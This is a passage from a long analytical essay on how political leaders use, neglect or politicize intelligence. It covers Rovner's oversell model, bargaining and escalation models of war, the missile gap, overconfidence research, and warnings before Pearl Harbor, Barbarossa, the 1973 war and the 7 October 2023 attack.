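The first is neglect, in which leaders ignore intelligence or use only the parts that suit them. Before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, its analysts doubted that it would win or that its Lebanese militia allies were reliable. According to Shlomo Gazit, whose account Rovner uses, Prime Minister Menachem Begin and Defence Minister Ariel Sharon did their best to keep the head of military intelligence out of cabinet meetings. Israel later let the militia into two refugee camps in Beirut, where the militiamen carried out a massacre.

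Excessive harmony, in which leaders and intelligence agencies don't challenge each other, looks like a healthy relationship until it fails. John F. Kennedy trusted the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, who assured him in 1961 that a landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had better prospects than the agency's successful operation in Guatemala had had. The landing depended on Cubans' resentment of Fidel Castro, which the CIA never seriously examined and the White House never asked it to examine. The agency was also judging its own operation, which gave it a reason to think well of the plan.

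Politicization means manipulating estimates to reflect policy preferences. Leaders do it directly when they demand particular findings or appoint compliant officials, and indirectly when they hint at what they want to read. Politicization can be hard to distinguish from neglect. A minister who quotes only the favourable paragraphs of a report is neglecting the rest, but if he does it to show analysts what he will accept next time, he is politicizing their work.

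Politicization is also hard to distinguish from good management. In the 1980s Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, edited analysts' drafts closely and sent many back. His supporters thought he was demanding rigour, but some analysts thought he was pressing them to write hawkish reports. According to The Wilson Quarterly, Jervis suspects that people's verdicts in such disputes depend on their side of the policy debate. Rovner therefore looks first for documents that show pressure. If none survive, he requires all three of these signs: several sources confirm the complaints, analysts suddenly depart from their normal methods, and the final estimate leaves out doubts or dissent that would embarrass the policy.

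Suspicion can make this worse. Richard Nixon believed that the CIA had quietly encouraged the myth of a Soviet lead in missiles, which helped Kennedy defeat him in 1960. As president he held the agency in contempt, and some of its analysts barely hid their dislike of him. Because he feared sabotage and they feared manipulation, each side had reason to assume the worst about the other's actions.

### Why leaders pressure analysts they could ignore

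A leader has no duty to follow an estimate, and anyone caught rewriting one risks a scandal. Rovner therefore asks why leaders ever bother. His answer, which he calls the oversell model, has four steps:

1. The leader publicly commits to a controversial policy. Changing course now would look weak.
2. A group at home that can damage the policy or the leader's career turns against it. This might be the voters, the legislature, the leader's own party or a single-issue lobby.
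3. To win over the doubters, the leader tries to show that the whole national security establishment agrees.
4. If the intelligence agencies disagree, or seem likely to, the leader presses them to change their conclusions.

Agencies matter so much in the third step because they hold secrets and have a reputation for independence. A senator can dispute a general's opinion but can't easily answer a president who says the decisive evidence is classified. The agencies' reputation also makes open disagreement with them dangerous for a leader. A leader committed to a policy looks irresolute if he accepts an unwelcome estimate and irrational if he openly rejects it, but he avoids both problems if the analysts change the estimate.

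The model predicts that leaders will ignore unwelcome estimates, rather than politicize them, when they have made no firm commitment or face no serious opposition. Rovner finds that Lyndon Johnson's administration ignored estimates on Vietnam in 1964 but politicized them in 1967. The model also predicts that leaders will apply direct pressure when commitment and opposition are both very strong, and subtler pressure when either is weaker.

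The timing of events in Gerald Ford's presidency fits the model. In his first year Ford publicly supported détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union, and resisted hardliners' calls for greater scrutiny of the intelligence agencies. Early in 1976, under pressure from the right of his party, he publicly abandoned détente. That May he authorized Team B, a group of well-known hardliners, to challenge the agencies' estimate of the Soviet threat. Rovner counts this as indirect politicization because the choice of critics signalled to analysts which way they should shift their estimates. With a more varied group of critics, the exercise would have looked much like the competitive analysis that reformers often recommend.

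Other explanations blame politicization on analysts who work too closely with leaders, or on agencies that depend on leaders for money and protection. Nixon kept the CIA at a distance, yet in 1969 his administration pressed for a more alarming estimate of the SS-9, a Soviet missile. This counts against the first explanation, under which he should have ignored the agency. Rovner concludes that domestic politics explains his cases better than personal relations or organizational design.

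His evidence is stronger on when pressure occurs than on how often. He examines five cases of politicization, including the American and British estimates of Iraq's weapons, and one case of neglect. Public commitments and organized opposition are common in democracies. If, for illustration, three-quarters of major foreign policies involved both, there would be about a 24 per cent chance (0.75⁵) of finding both in all five cases even if they had no effect on politicization. The sequence of events within each case is better evidence that these conditions lead to pressure than their presence alone. To learn how often they do, one would also need to count the leaders who faced both conditions but left dissenting analysts alone.

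### Leaders who cannot see the danger and leaders who accept it

A leader who persists against the evidence may have failed to take it in, or may understand it and accept the risk. Jervis notes that persisting with a failing policy can be rational for a leader, though not for the country, if changing course would harm him almost as much as eventual failure.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a war has a 30 per cent chance of success. Success would do the leader no political harm, defeat after more fighting would do him 100 units of harm, and withdrawal now would do him 90. The expected harm from fighting on is 0.7 × 100 = 70, so he prefers it to withdrawal. For the country, success also does no harm and a later defeat does 100 units, but withdrawal now does only 20. The leader gains from fighting on whenever the chance of success is above 10 per cent, but the country gains only when it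 is above 80 per cent. If an analyst halved or doubled the 30 per cent estimate, it would still fall between those two figures, and the leader would still fight on.

Suppose another leader shares the country's costs but wrongly believes the chance of success is 90 per cent. He also fights on, but would withdraw if analysts could convince him that the true figure is 30 per cent. Better evidence could therefore help the mistaken leader, while the gambler would need different incentives, such as a lighter punishment from the legislature for withdrawing.

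Real leaders are harder to sort into those who gambled knowingly and those who didn't see the odds. Jervis observes that leaders resist seeing failure roughly in proportion to how much it would hurt them, so the same stakes may lead one leader to gamble and keep another from seeing the odds. Private letters and diaries can help if they show a leader admitting doubts that he denied in public. The lack of a fallback plan is weaker evidence that a leader didn't see the danger, because a leader who expects trouble may avoid making a plan for fear that it will leak.

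### Missing information or unwelcome information

Leaders who don't want information will avoid asking for it, demand more proof of bad news than of good, or punish the people who bring it. If they only lacked information, we would expect them to ask for it and change course when it arrived. In the 1930s, a unit of Japanese military intelligence found that the war in China was draining the economy instead of securing raw materials. The army reorganized the unit and pushed it aside. If the army had only lacked facts, it would have had good reason to ask the unit for more.

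A leader may have rejected a report because it was poor, so historians need to check whether he trusted the same source when it brought welcome news. The best comparison keeps the leader and the quality of the reports constant while the political stakes change. If he becomes less willing to listen as the stakes rise, a lack of information cannot fully explain his decisions. If the files contain no report, analysts may still have had the information but stopped writing what they knew he would reject.

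### Whether correcting beliefs can change motives

People who think better information leads to safer decisions can reply that motives depend partly on beliefs. Johnson, for instance, was determined to hold South Vietnam partly because he believed its neighbours would otherwise fall to communism. If a leader gives up a belief like that, the motive weakens.

The reply is more convincing for some beliefs than for others. Jervis finds that people rarely change their minds on the broadest questions, and that the long debate over Soviet intentions converted very few. Physical facts are easier to establish, and photographs can settle an argument about how many missiles a country has much better than one about what its rulers intend. Dwight Eisenhower, who championed spy planes and the first photographic satellites, knew that the supposed Soviet lead in missiles did not exist. Rovner says the planes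 and satellites had immediate consequences for grand strategy.

Jervis argues that intelligence has the most effect after leaders have turned to a problem but before they have made up their minds, which is often a short period. He thinks George W. Bush might have accepted a finding that Iraq had shelved its weapons programmes if that had been the standard view when Bush took office.

An Allied operation in the autumn of 1944 shows how quickly the chance for intelligence to change a decision can pass. Eisenhower, then the Allied commander in Europe, had approved a plan to drop paratroops deep in German-held territory, as far as Arnhem, partly to placate the British general Bernard Montgomery, whose larger plan he had turned down. Shortly before the attack, codebreakers discovered that the Germans had more and better-trained troops in the area than the Allies had expected. Jervis judges that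 the operation would never have been approved if the Allies had known this earlier. But reversing the decision at that late stage would have reopened the quarrel among the Allies, and the commanders went ahead.

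## The case that better information can make leaders bolder

The hopeful and sceptical positions disagree about whether leaders use good information, but both assume that a leader who did use it would be safer. The best-known argument for that assumption comes from bargaining theory. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because war is costly, both sides would do better to agree on its eventual outcome without fighting. Suppose two states dispute $100 and war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect $30 from war, and both would be better off with any split that gives them more than that. But if each is certain of victory, each expects $80 from war, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

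At least one of them must be mistaken, and they could find out by comparing what they know. According to Fearon, they don't because each has reasons to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it to keep a planned attack a surprise. German leaders could have asked Britain in 1914 whether it would fight, but they would have had little reason to believe the answer. Statements alone are unconvincing because a weak state can make the same ones as a strong state. Governments therefore take actions that a bluffing state would be less willing to take, such as mobilizing troops, and these may raise the risk of war.

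If spies could supply the facts that governments hide, this cause of war should weaken. Fearon's other main cause, that states cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain, would remain. A declining state may attack a rising one because it does not trust the rising state's promises about its future behavior, and an accurate forecast of the rival's growth could make that attack more likely. Erik Gartzke, whose doubts about foreseeing war Mastro cites, replies in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

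### Partial knowledge of a rival

In Fearon's simplest model, a leader who knows exactly how much a rival will tolerate boldly demands that much and gets it without a war. Partial knowledge can be more dangerous than either full knowledge or ignorance.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a challenger and a defender dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost the challenger 20. A tough defender would lose 10 by fighting and a weak one 40, so the tough one accepts any deal that leaves it at least 40, and the weak one any deal that leaves it at least 10. The challenger can demand 60, which either would concede, or 90, which only a weak defender would concede. War is worth 30 to the challenger. If the defender is tough with probability t, demanding 90 brings an average of

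90 × (1 − t) + 30 × t = 90 − 60t,

which is better than a safe 60 only if t is below one half.

The challenger thinks the defender is 60 per cent likely to be tough, so it demands 60 and there is no war. Its spies then recruit an imperfect source. Half the time, the source's reports raise the estimate to 80 per cent, and the demand does not change. The other half of the time, they lower it to 40 per cent, and the challenger demands 90. In 40 per cent of those cases the defender is tough and fights, so the overall risk of war has risen from zero to 20 per cent. The challenger has made no error, since its average gain has risen from 60 to 63. A perfect source would have kept the risk at zero.

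The result depends on the challenger's first estimate. If that had been 40 per cent, the challenger would have demanded 90 from the beginning, with a 40 per cent risk of war. A source that moved the estimate to 20 or 60 per cent, equally often, would have reduced that risk to 10 per cent. In this example, intelligence makes a leader bolder when uncertainty had kept him cautious.

### A model of escalation

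Leaders may also be uncertain about how much they themselves stand to gain. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study what happens when they learn more about this. Their model has four steps:

1. Each of two parties privately estimates what winning would be worth to it.
2. The confrontation escalates towards a point at which disaster strikes. Chance sets that point, and neither party knows where it is.
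3. Each party decides how far to go before conceding.
4. If one party concedes before disaster strikes, it receives a safe payoff of 1, and the other receives 1 plus the value of the prize. If disaster comes first, both receive nothing.

"Peace" here means that one party concedes in time. A party continues until the added danger of going further outweighs its expected gain, which is the chance that its rival will give in multiplied by the value of the prize. Parties that estimate a higher expected gain therefore hold out longer.

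Better self-knowledge spreads out governments' estimates of what a dispute is worth to them without changing the average. A government that has never studied the value of a disputed strait can only assume an average one. A government that has studied it may find that the strait is worth very little, and concede earlier, or that it is worth a great deal, and resist longer. Because the confrontation ends as soon as either party concedes, the earlier concessions have more effect. Sorokin and Winter prove that when the parties start out alike and both learn more, peace becomes more likely and each party is better off on average.

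Their formula for the probability of peace, q, is

q = 2 ∫₀¹ (1 − u) e^(−Z(u)) du, where Z(u) = ∫₀ᵘ ν(v) ÷ (1 − v) dv.

Here u is a party's rank, from 0 for the lowest possible estimate to 1 for the highest, and ν(v) is the estimate at rank v. Z(u) measures how much danger a party of rank u will accept before conceding, and e^(−Z(u)) is the chance that disaster has not happened by then. The factor 2(1 − u) reflects how likely that party is to have the lower estimate of the two, and so to concede first. If estimates are spread evenly between a and b, the formula reduces to

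q = 2 ∫₀¹ (1 − u)^(1 + b) e^((b − a)u) du.

The table shows the author's calculation from this formula for three cases.

| Range of estimates | Average | What the case represents | Chance of peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 | Starting point | 83.5% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | Better information, same average | 87.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | Same spread as the second case, higher stakes | 72.6% |

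Better information on both sides reduces the chance of disaster from 16.5 to 12.7 per cent. Raising every estimate by 0.5 then more than doubles that chance, to 27.4 per cent. Information can have a larger effect when the prize might be very valuable. Sorokin and Winter find that if the prize's true value could be anything from 0 to 10, giving both parties full information instead of none raises the chance of peace from 28.6 to 53.3 per cent.

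When only one party learns more, the effect depends on whether the two started out alike. If they did, a small improvement on one side still helps, by about half as much as the same improvement on both. If they did not, better information on one side can do harm. In one of Sorokin and Winter's examples, one party knows exactly what the prize is worth to it, while the other knows little more than the average. The poorly informed party gives in almost immediately to most opponents, so the chance of peace is above 99.99 per cent. If it then becomes fully informed, the chance of peace falls to 87.3 per cent, because it no longer gives in so readily and the two sides spend longer in danger.

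The model also suggests that some common safety measures may not make peace more likely. If hotlines or better early warning make disaster less likely at every stage of a confrontation, both parties escalate further until they have accepted as much danger as before, and the chance of peace does not change. Sorokin and Winter note that such measures may help in other ways, for example by limiting the damage. The added escalation fully offsets the safety gained only if both parties know the new odds and adjust to them perfectly, which real governments are unlikely to do. But even a partial adjustment would offset some of it.

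All these results concern what a party knows about its own stakes, which are assumed to be unrelated to its rival's. Most intelligence work concerns the rival, so the model cannot be used to predict whether more spying would bring peace. It does show that the effect of better information depends on what the parties learn and which of them learns it.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a discussion among historians and a former CIA officer, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalls a 1957 forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 200 by 1961. It turned out to have four.

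Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake. Khrushchev knew he was behind and, according to the historian Tim Naftali, feared the United States would take advantage if it found out. He also had a spy with access to American intelligence estimates, so he could see what Washington believed. Fearon's theory predicts this kind of bluff. American spy planes and satellites eventually exposed Khrushchev's. The American estimate of September 1961, as printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the number of Soviet intercontinental launchers to between 10 and 25. The air force's intelligence chief dissented and estimated about 50.

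Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, recalled in an interview with WGBH that he and his colleagues had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). He announced this on 21 October in a speech at Hot Springs, Virginia, which President Kennedy had read beforehand. Gilpatric said the administration wanted to convince the Soviet Union that America would meet any threat to Berlin, and to persuade its allies to accept a new defence strategy. Better intelligence had allowed Washington to take a firmer public line.

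Naftali says that Khrushchev told the Soviet leadership that the Americans would now do what he had been doing and use military strength to frighten others into concessions. He decided to frighten them in return by putting pressure on them around the world. Naftali believes that this led to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

Other historians think the exposure mattered less. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, ranks correcting the nuclear imbalance and defending Cuba as Khrushchev's two strongest motives. Missiles in Cuba would have doubled or tripled the number of Soviet warheads that could reach the United States. Morgan ranks the loss of the bluff lower, as one of several setbacks that left Khrushchev needing a success. The imbalance would have existed even if the Americans had never discovered it, although it mattered more to Khrushchev once he could no longer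 hide it.

The announcement provoked Khrushchev, and Kennedy could have known the truth without publishing it. He and his brother had a private channel to Khrushchev, but Naftali finds no sign that anyone in the administration suggested using it to tell Khrushchev that his bluff had failed. A private message might have been less humiliating, but it would not have reassured the allies.

Ignorance had also been dangerous. Morgan notes that belief in the missile gap contributed to the American decision to put missiles in Europe. Fifteen of them went to Turkey, which offended Khrushchev and gave him another motive for sending missiles to Cuba. The false estimate and its correction may therefore both have helped cause the Cuban missile crisis. The correction also reduced American fears of a surprise attack. If American leaders had kept believing in a large Soviet missile force, they might have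 reacted more dangerously to a false alarm.

### Intelligence that makes a first strike look possible

Intelligence about an enemy's nuclear weapons can reveal where to hit them. Strategists call attacks on the enemy's weapons, rather than its cities, "counterforce." The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that more accurate missiles and better sensors have made nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. This could tempt the better-informed side to strike first in a crisis, or at least to press harder because it thinks the other side cannot retaliate.

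An invented example shows why finding the weapons matters. Suppose a country has 20 launchers, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one it has located. If it has located half of them, an attack leaves an average of 10.5. If it has located them all, the average falls to 1, and there is about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) that none survives. Better weapons alone could not achieve this, because an attacker that had located only half the launchers would leave the other 10 intact even with perfect accuracy.

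In September 1961, American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, but their estimate also shows why a first strike would not have been safe. The launch sites were not hardened against attack, although anti-aircraft missiles nearby defended them. The analysts estimated that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where intercontinental missiles were most likely to be, so they allowed for undetected ones. Most of the Soviet ability to hit the United States lay in bombers and submarines, and another 250 to 300 launchers held shorter-range missiles, mostly within reach of Europe. A president who considered only the intercontinental launchers could have badly misjudged what would follow an attack.

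The side being watched may become more dangerous too. If it believes its rival has found its missiles, it may plan to fire them at the first sign of attack, which makes a false alarm more likely to start a war. Moving or hiding the missiles is less risky, but it denies the rival information that could be reassuring. Fearon mentions fear of becoming vulnerable as one reason states conceal their capabilities. Full disclosure would let two governments agree about who is stronger, but it might show one of them that it could win by attacking first.

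Knowledge of nuclear forces can also reduce danger. Satellite pictures showing that an opponent is not preparing to strike give a leader less reason to strike first. But an attacker might use the same pictures to choose targets. The pictures' effect on safety depends partly on whether enough of the opponent's weapons would survive an attack, and on whether both sides know it.

### Confidence and accuracy

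Leaders may also become bolder because they have received more information, even if it has taught them little. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave psychologists and students a man's case history in four instalments, and asked the same multiple-choice questions about him after each one. Their average confidence rose from 33 to 53 per cent, while their accuracy rose only from 26 to 28 per cent. A leader whose confidence and accuracy changed in the same way, and who acted only when at least 50 per cent confident, would hold back after the first instalment and go ahead after the fourth, with almost the same chance of being right.

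Richards Heuer, who spent much of his career at the CIA, argued that once experienced intelligence analysts have the minimum they need for a judgement, further details generally make them more confident but not more accurate. This applies best to details that repeat or elaborate on what analysts already believe. It applies less to evidence that contradicts their expectations, such as a satellite photograph that shows four missiles where they expected 200.

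National security officials are prone to overconfidence. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 officials he surveyed at four military colleges. Statements that they rated as 90 per cent likely to be true were true only 58 per cent of the time. He calculates that 96 per cent of the officials would have done better if they had been less certain of every judgement. They also judged statements to be true too readily. Friedman suggests that this tendency could explain both exaggerated threats and wars in which each side expects to win.

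These were quick answers to a survey, not finished intelligence estimates, and careful work may be better. Friedman cites a study in which David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were too cautious overall. Friedman also did not vary how much the officials knew, so his results don't show whether more reports would have made them more overconfident. Two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence, which suggests that it is at least partly correctable.

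### An experiment with numbers and words

Intelligence agencies often express uncertainty in words, partly because they worry that numbers would look more scientific than they are. If they are right, a leader might take a risk on "80 per cent" that he would refuse on "very likely". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017).

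One group of 208 officials read three invented proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. A second group of 199 read only the hostage case. Officials in both groups were randomly assigned to see the probabilities as words or as percentages. They then rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

In the second group, seeing numbers reduced average support for the rescue from 5.33 to 4.52, about half a standard deviation, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. In the first group, support for action fell by only 0.10 overall, which could easily have been chance. In a parallel test on 1,458 members of the public, it fell clearly, by 0.45. None of the three groups became bolder overall when they saw numbers, and two became more cautious.

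The experiment did not establish why. One possibility is that numbers make a chain of uncertain steps easier to judge, because readers can multiply percentages. In the middle version of the hostage case, the hostages were "likely" to be at the compound and, if they were there, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. The corresponding figures were 65 and 80 per cent, which together give a 52 per cent chance of success, lower than the wording might suggest.

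Greater caution is not always safer, since the hostages may die if a rescue is delayed. The officials also had nothing at stake, and most were colonels or their equivalents, not heads of government. Both versions contained the same intelligence, so the experiment tested the effect of more precise wording, not of more information. The experiment is evidence against the fear that numbers alone make leaders reckless, but it does not show whether more intelligence reports would.

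Using numbers had a worse effect on the people making the estimates. Friedman and colleagues asked the first group 35 questions about world affairs, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages chose more extreme probabilities than those who answered in words, and their errors, on a standard measure, were 14 per cent larger. The weakest performers accounted for most of the gap. Among officials who scored above the median, those who used numbers did not do significantly worse than those who used words.

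## Were leaders warned before surprise attacks?

Surprise attacks help show whether leaders lack information or refuse to believe it, because no leader wants to be caught unprepared. A president may ignore a gloomy estimate of his own war to protect a policy, but he gains nothing from losing a fleet at anchor. Still, preparing for an attack costs money, may alarm the other side, and sometimes means admitting that a policy has failed.

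### Pearl Harbor, 1941

In early December 1941, American leaders expected war with Japan at any moment, but not at Pearl Harbor, the Pacific Fleet's base in Hawaii. In January, according to E-International Relations, the navy's war plans chief had prepared a letter warning that a war could easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet there. But the Navy Department's formal "war warning" of 27 November, reproduced in *Pearl Harbor Warnings* from OLLI at George Mason University, named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as the likely targets. Ten days later, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor and killed about 2,400 Americans.

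The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), distinguished signals, which are clues that point to a particular enemy move, from the irrelevant or contradictory clues around them, which she called noise. She argued that American officials had plenty of signals but could not pick them out, and that historians can do so only because they know what happened next.

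The most famous signal Wohlstetter describes is a message of 24 September 1941 from Tokyo to its consulate in Honolulu, asking it to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. American codebreakers had translated it by 9 October. The noise that obscured it included Tokyo's requests for news of ships at Manila, Panama and ports on the American west coast. On the morning of the attack, radar operators in Hawaii saw a large formation of aircraft approaching, but the officer they telephoned took it for a flight of American bombers that was due from California.

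A signal is only as strong as it is rare when nothing is afoot. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst sees a 5 per cent chance that Japan is planning a raid on Pearl Harbor. If it is, Tokyo will certainly ask about ships there, but there is a 50 per cent chance that it will ask anyway. A request then raises the analyst's estimate to

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.10.

If there were only a 10 per cent chance that Tokyo would ask for ships' positions area by area without such a plan, that request would raise the estimated probability of a plan to about 34 per cent. The analyst would have to compare the request with those about other ports to see that it was different. The commanders in Hawaii could not make that comparison because Washington never sent them the message.

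David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, argued in a 1991 article that the United States failed to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor because it had not collected enough intelligence, and that there were no decisive signals to find. The Japanese fleet kept radio silence, and Tokyo had not told its own diplomats about the attack, so their cables could not reveal it. The Japanese navy's main code might have revealed more, but American codebreakers needed months of work after the attack to break it, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*.

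Kahn is probably right about tactical warning, which failed at the first of the five steps because nobody on the American side had accurate information about this particular raid. Strategic warning did reach the commanders in Hawaii, and the army's General Walter Short believed it and acted on it. But he thought sabotage was the main danger, so he had his aircraft parked close together where sentries could watch them, which made them easier to bomb. In Short's case, the warning failed at the last step, because it changed his choice for the worse.

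### Stalin and the German invasion, 1941

Joseph Stalin had far better information than the Americans in Hawaii. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. In *What Stalin Knew*, David Murphy, a former CIA specialist on the Soviet Union, uses Soviet archives to trace what Stalin had heard, and argues that he had known virtually everything for months. Publishers Weekly's review of the book summarizes the evidence: spies inside the German government reported the invasion plans, Britain and the United States sent warnings, and Soviet agents watched the German army move east.

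Some of Stalin's reasons for disbelieving the warnings were sound. He thought Hitler would not risk a second front before defeating Britain, and he suspected the British, who badly needed Germany to have another enemy. In the interview *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, Kirill Anderson tells Martina Carr that the Soviet government knew Germany was preparing for war and was preparing too, but that the warnings gave different dates. Hitler had first planned the attack for May, and some of the dates were wrong only because he postponed it. By June, a source who had truthfully reported the May date seemed to have lied.

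German officials tried to deceive the Soviets about the troops that Soviet agents could see in the east, saying they were there to prepare for an invasion of Britain, out of range of British bombers. They also spread rumours that Hitler would make demands before he attacked, so Stalin expected an ultimatum that never came. Murphy describes two letters in which Hitler supposedly assured Stalin that Germany would never invade. A reviewer for HistoryNet thinks Murphy's brief treatment of the letters raises more questions than it answers, but the case for deception does not depend on them.

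Stalin's officials had learned to agree with him. In March 1941 the head of military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, forwarded reports of German war plans but advised that talk of war that spring was probably disinformation. Stalin had dismissed Golikov's more outspoken predecessor and later had him shot. In mid-June, when a source in the German air ministry reported that preparations for war were complete, Stalin scrawled an obscenity on the report.

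The warnings failed at the third step, belief, although Stalin mainly disbelieved the timing. Fear of provoking Hitler might justify his refusal to mobilize, but it does not explain why he left so much of the air force exposed, since scattering and camouflaging aircraft would hardly have provoked anyone. The Soviet Union lost more than a thousand aircraft on the first day, most of them on the ground.

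### Israel, 1973

Israel was unready for war in October 1973 because it relied on an assumption that had once been sound. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry led by the president of Israel's Supreme Court, called it "the conception". The assumption was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Late in 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight for limited aims without that air power. This made the conception obsolete, but Israeli analysts were still watching Egypt's air force for signs that Egypt was ready for war.

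Some junior officers saw the danger. The Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* recounts that on 1 and 3 October, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov of Southern Command submitted papers on Egypt's preparations for war to his superior. Military Intelligence reprimanded another officer who warned of a Syrian attack, according to Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*. The commission found that the head of Military Intelligence, Eli Zeira, did not report that war would begin on 6 October until about 4.30 a.m. that day. He said it would begin at six in the evening, but it began at about two in the afternoon.

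The Americans made a similar mistake without sharing Israel's doctrine. Penney (2012), in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, reports that an American review in December 1973 called the intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", though not conclusive. CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* explains that the agency's analysts thought Arab military weakness made an attack unlikely. They did not explore whether leaders might risk defeat for political gain, as Sadat did.

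Israel's leaders knew about the troops on their borders, but the estimate they received with this information gave a harmless explanation for it. For most of the crisis, then, the failure was at the first step, inside the intelligence service. Two other accounts place some of the fault with the leaders themselves. King Hussein of Jordan met Prime Minister Golda Meir secretly in late September, and early press reports claimed that he told her an attack was coming, though what he said is still disputed, according to Brookings' *Enigma*. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) describes an argument that Israel's leaders placed too much faith in a secret technical source, the "special means of collection". Leaders who trust such a source can take a lack of warning from it as evidence that no attack is coming.

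*Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, an essay in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, argues that documents from the period disprove the claim that the conception caused the surprise, and that the commission needed a plausible charge against the intelligence officers. Hours before agreeing to serve, one commission member had asked Meir's confidants whether she would make him a minister. That is a good reason to doubt how the commission divided the blame, but the reports were still ignored.

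### Israel, 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had held a version of the plan, which the army called "Jericho Wall", since 2018. According to ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu heard of it that year, and Military Intelligence obtained a more detailed version in May 2022. The plan went far beyond the worst case Southern Command had prepared for, in which several dozen attackers crossed the border at six to eight points.

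The prevailing assumption was that Hamas feared Israel's response and wanted a long-term arrangement. Most senior officers therefore read the plan as a guide to building up Hamas's forces and worried more about Hamas's rockets. Two or three junior intelligence officers insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. In July 2022 the head of the operations division ordered preparations based on the plan, but ynetnews reports that no action followed.

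Information also failed to reach some senior officers within the army. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, has said he learned of the plan only after the attack, although he had earlier led both Military Intelligence and Southern Command. Some senior officers who read the plan in the year before the attack did not know its core dated from 2018. If they had known Hamas had been developing it for five years, it would have seemed less fanciful, and they might have asked for more troops on the border.

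After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel tried to prevent another such failure by strengthening analysis outside Military Intelligence and setting up a devil's advocate unit inside it, according to Al Majalla's *The fight over Israel's October 7 inquiry*. In the weeks before the Hamas attack, the army also appointed "red teams" to challenge its view of Hamas, but at the end of September 2023 they largely endorsed that view. The intelligence scholar Uri Bar-Joseph, quoted in Milshtein's *50 years and one day* (2026), says that many people inside Military Intelligence gave warnings in 1973 and Zeira ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. A devil's advocate can draw attention to doubts that have been suppressed, but this helps much less when hardly anyone has doubts.

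An expert committee under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, reviewed the army's 25 internal investigations and reported in November 2025. Israel National News lists the six causes it identified, including a mistaken idea of the threat, the failure to deal with Jericho Wall, and poor decisions on the night before the attack. According to the committee's official summary, quoted in JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, the information the army already held "could and should have led to an alert". The committee's members knew the outcome, so Wohlstetter's caution about hindsight applies to them as well. The army had the plan but not the date. Jericho Wall was still detailed enough to justify a stronger garrison, so the failure came mainly at the second step for Halevi and at the third for the officers who read the plan.

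### Which leaders the Israeli inquiries examined

The official inquiries after October 2023 have looked mostly at soldiers. In its first investigation, published in February 2025, the army admitted a "complete failure" to prevent the attack (Sasipornkarn, 2025, *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*). That November the new chief of staff dismissed several senior officers (Connor, 2025, *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'*). Turgeman's committee did not examine dealings between the army and the government. A further panel on Jericho Wall, led by Roni Numa, also a retired general, has no authority over politicians either, and in July 2026 Numa was still investigating why the army had misunderstood Hamas's plans (Israel National News, 2026, *October 7th massacre*).

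The State Comptroller, who audits the government, had planned four reports on the attack, but the High Court ruled in June 2026 that he lacked the authority for them (Bendel 2026, reporting for ynet).

In September 2023 the head of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, told Netanyahu that the situation was grave and that several fronts might well erupt together. Netanyahu replied that the aim was calm, according to original documents that ynet published in *The Lines Netanyahu Omitted* (2026, in Hebrew). Bergman and Robovitch (2026) reported that two months earlier he had rejected the same official's proposal for a more aggressive strategy against Hamas. Netanyahu told the Comptroller that he had wanted to kill Hamas's leaders but the security chiefs refused. Bergman and Robovitch also reported allegations that his office took control of recordings of secret meetings and may have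 altered minutes (*And Then Netanyahu Shouted*, 2026). His office calls the allegations false.

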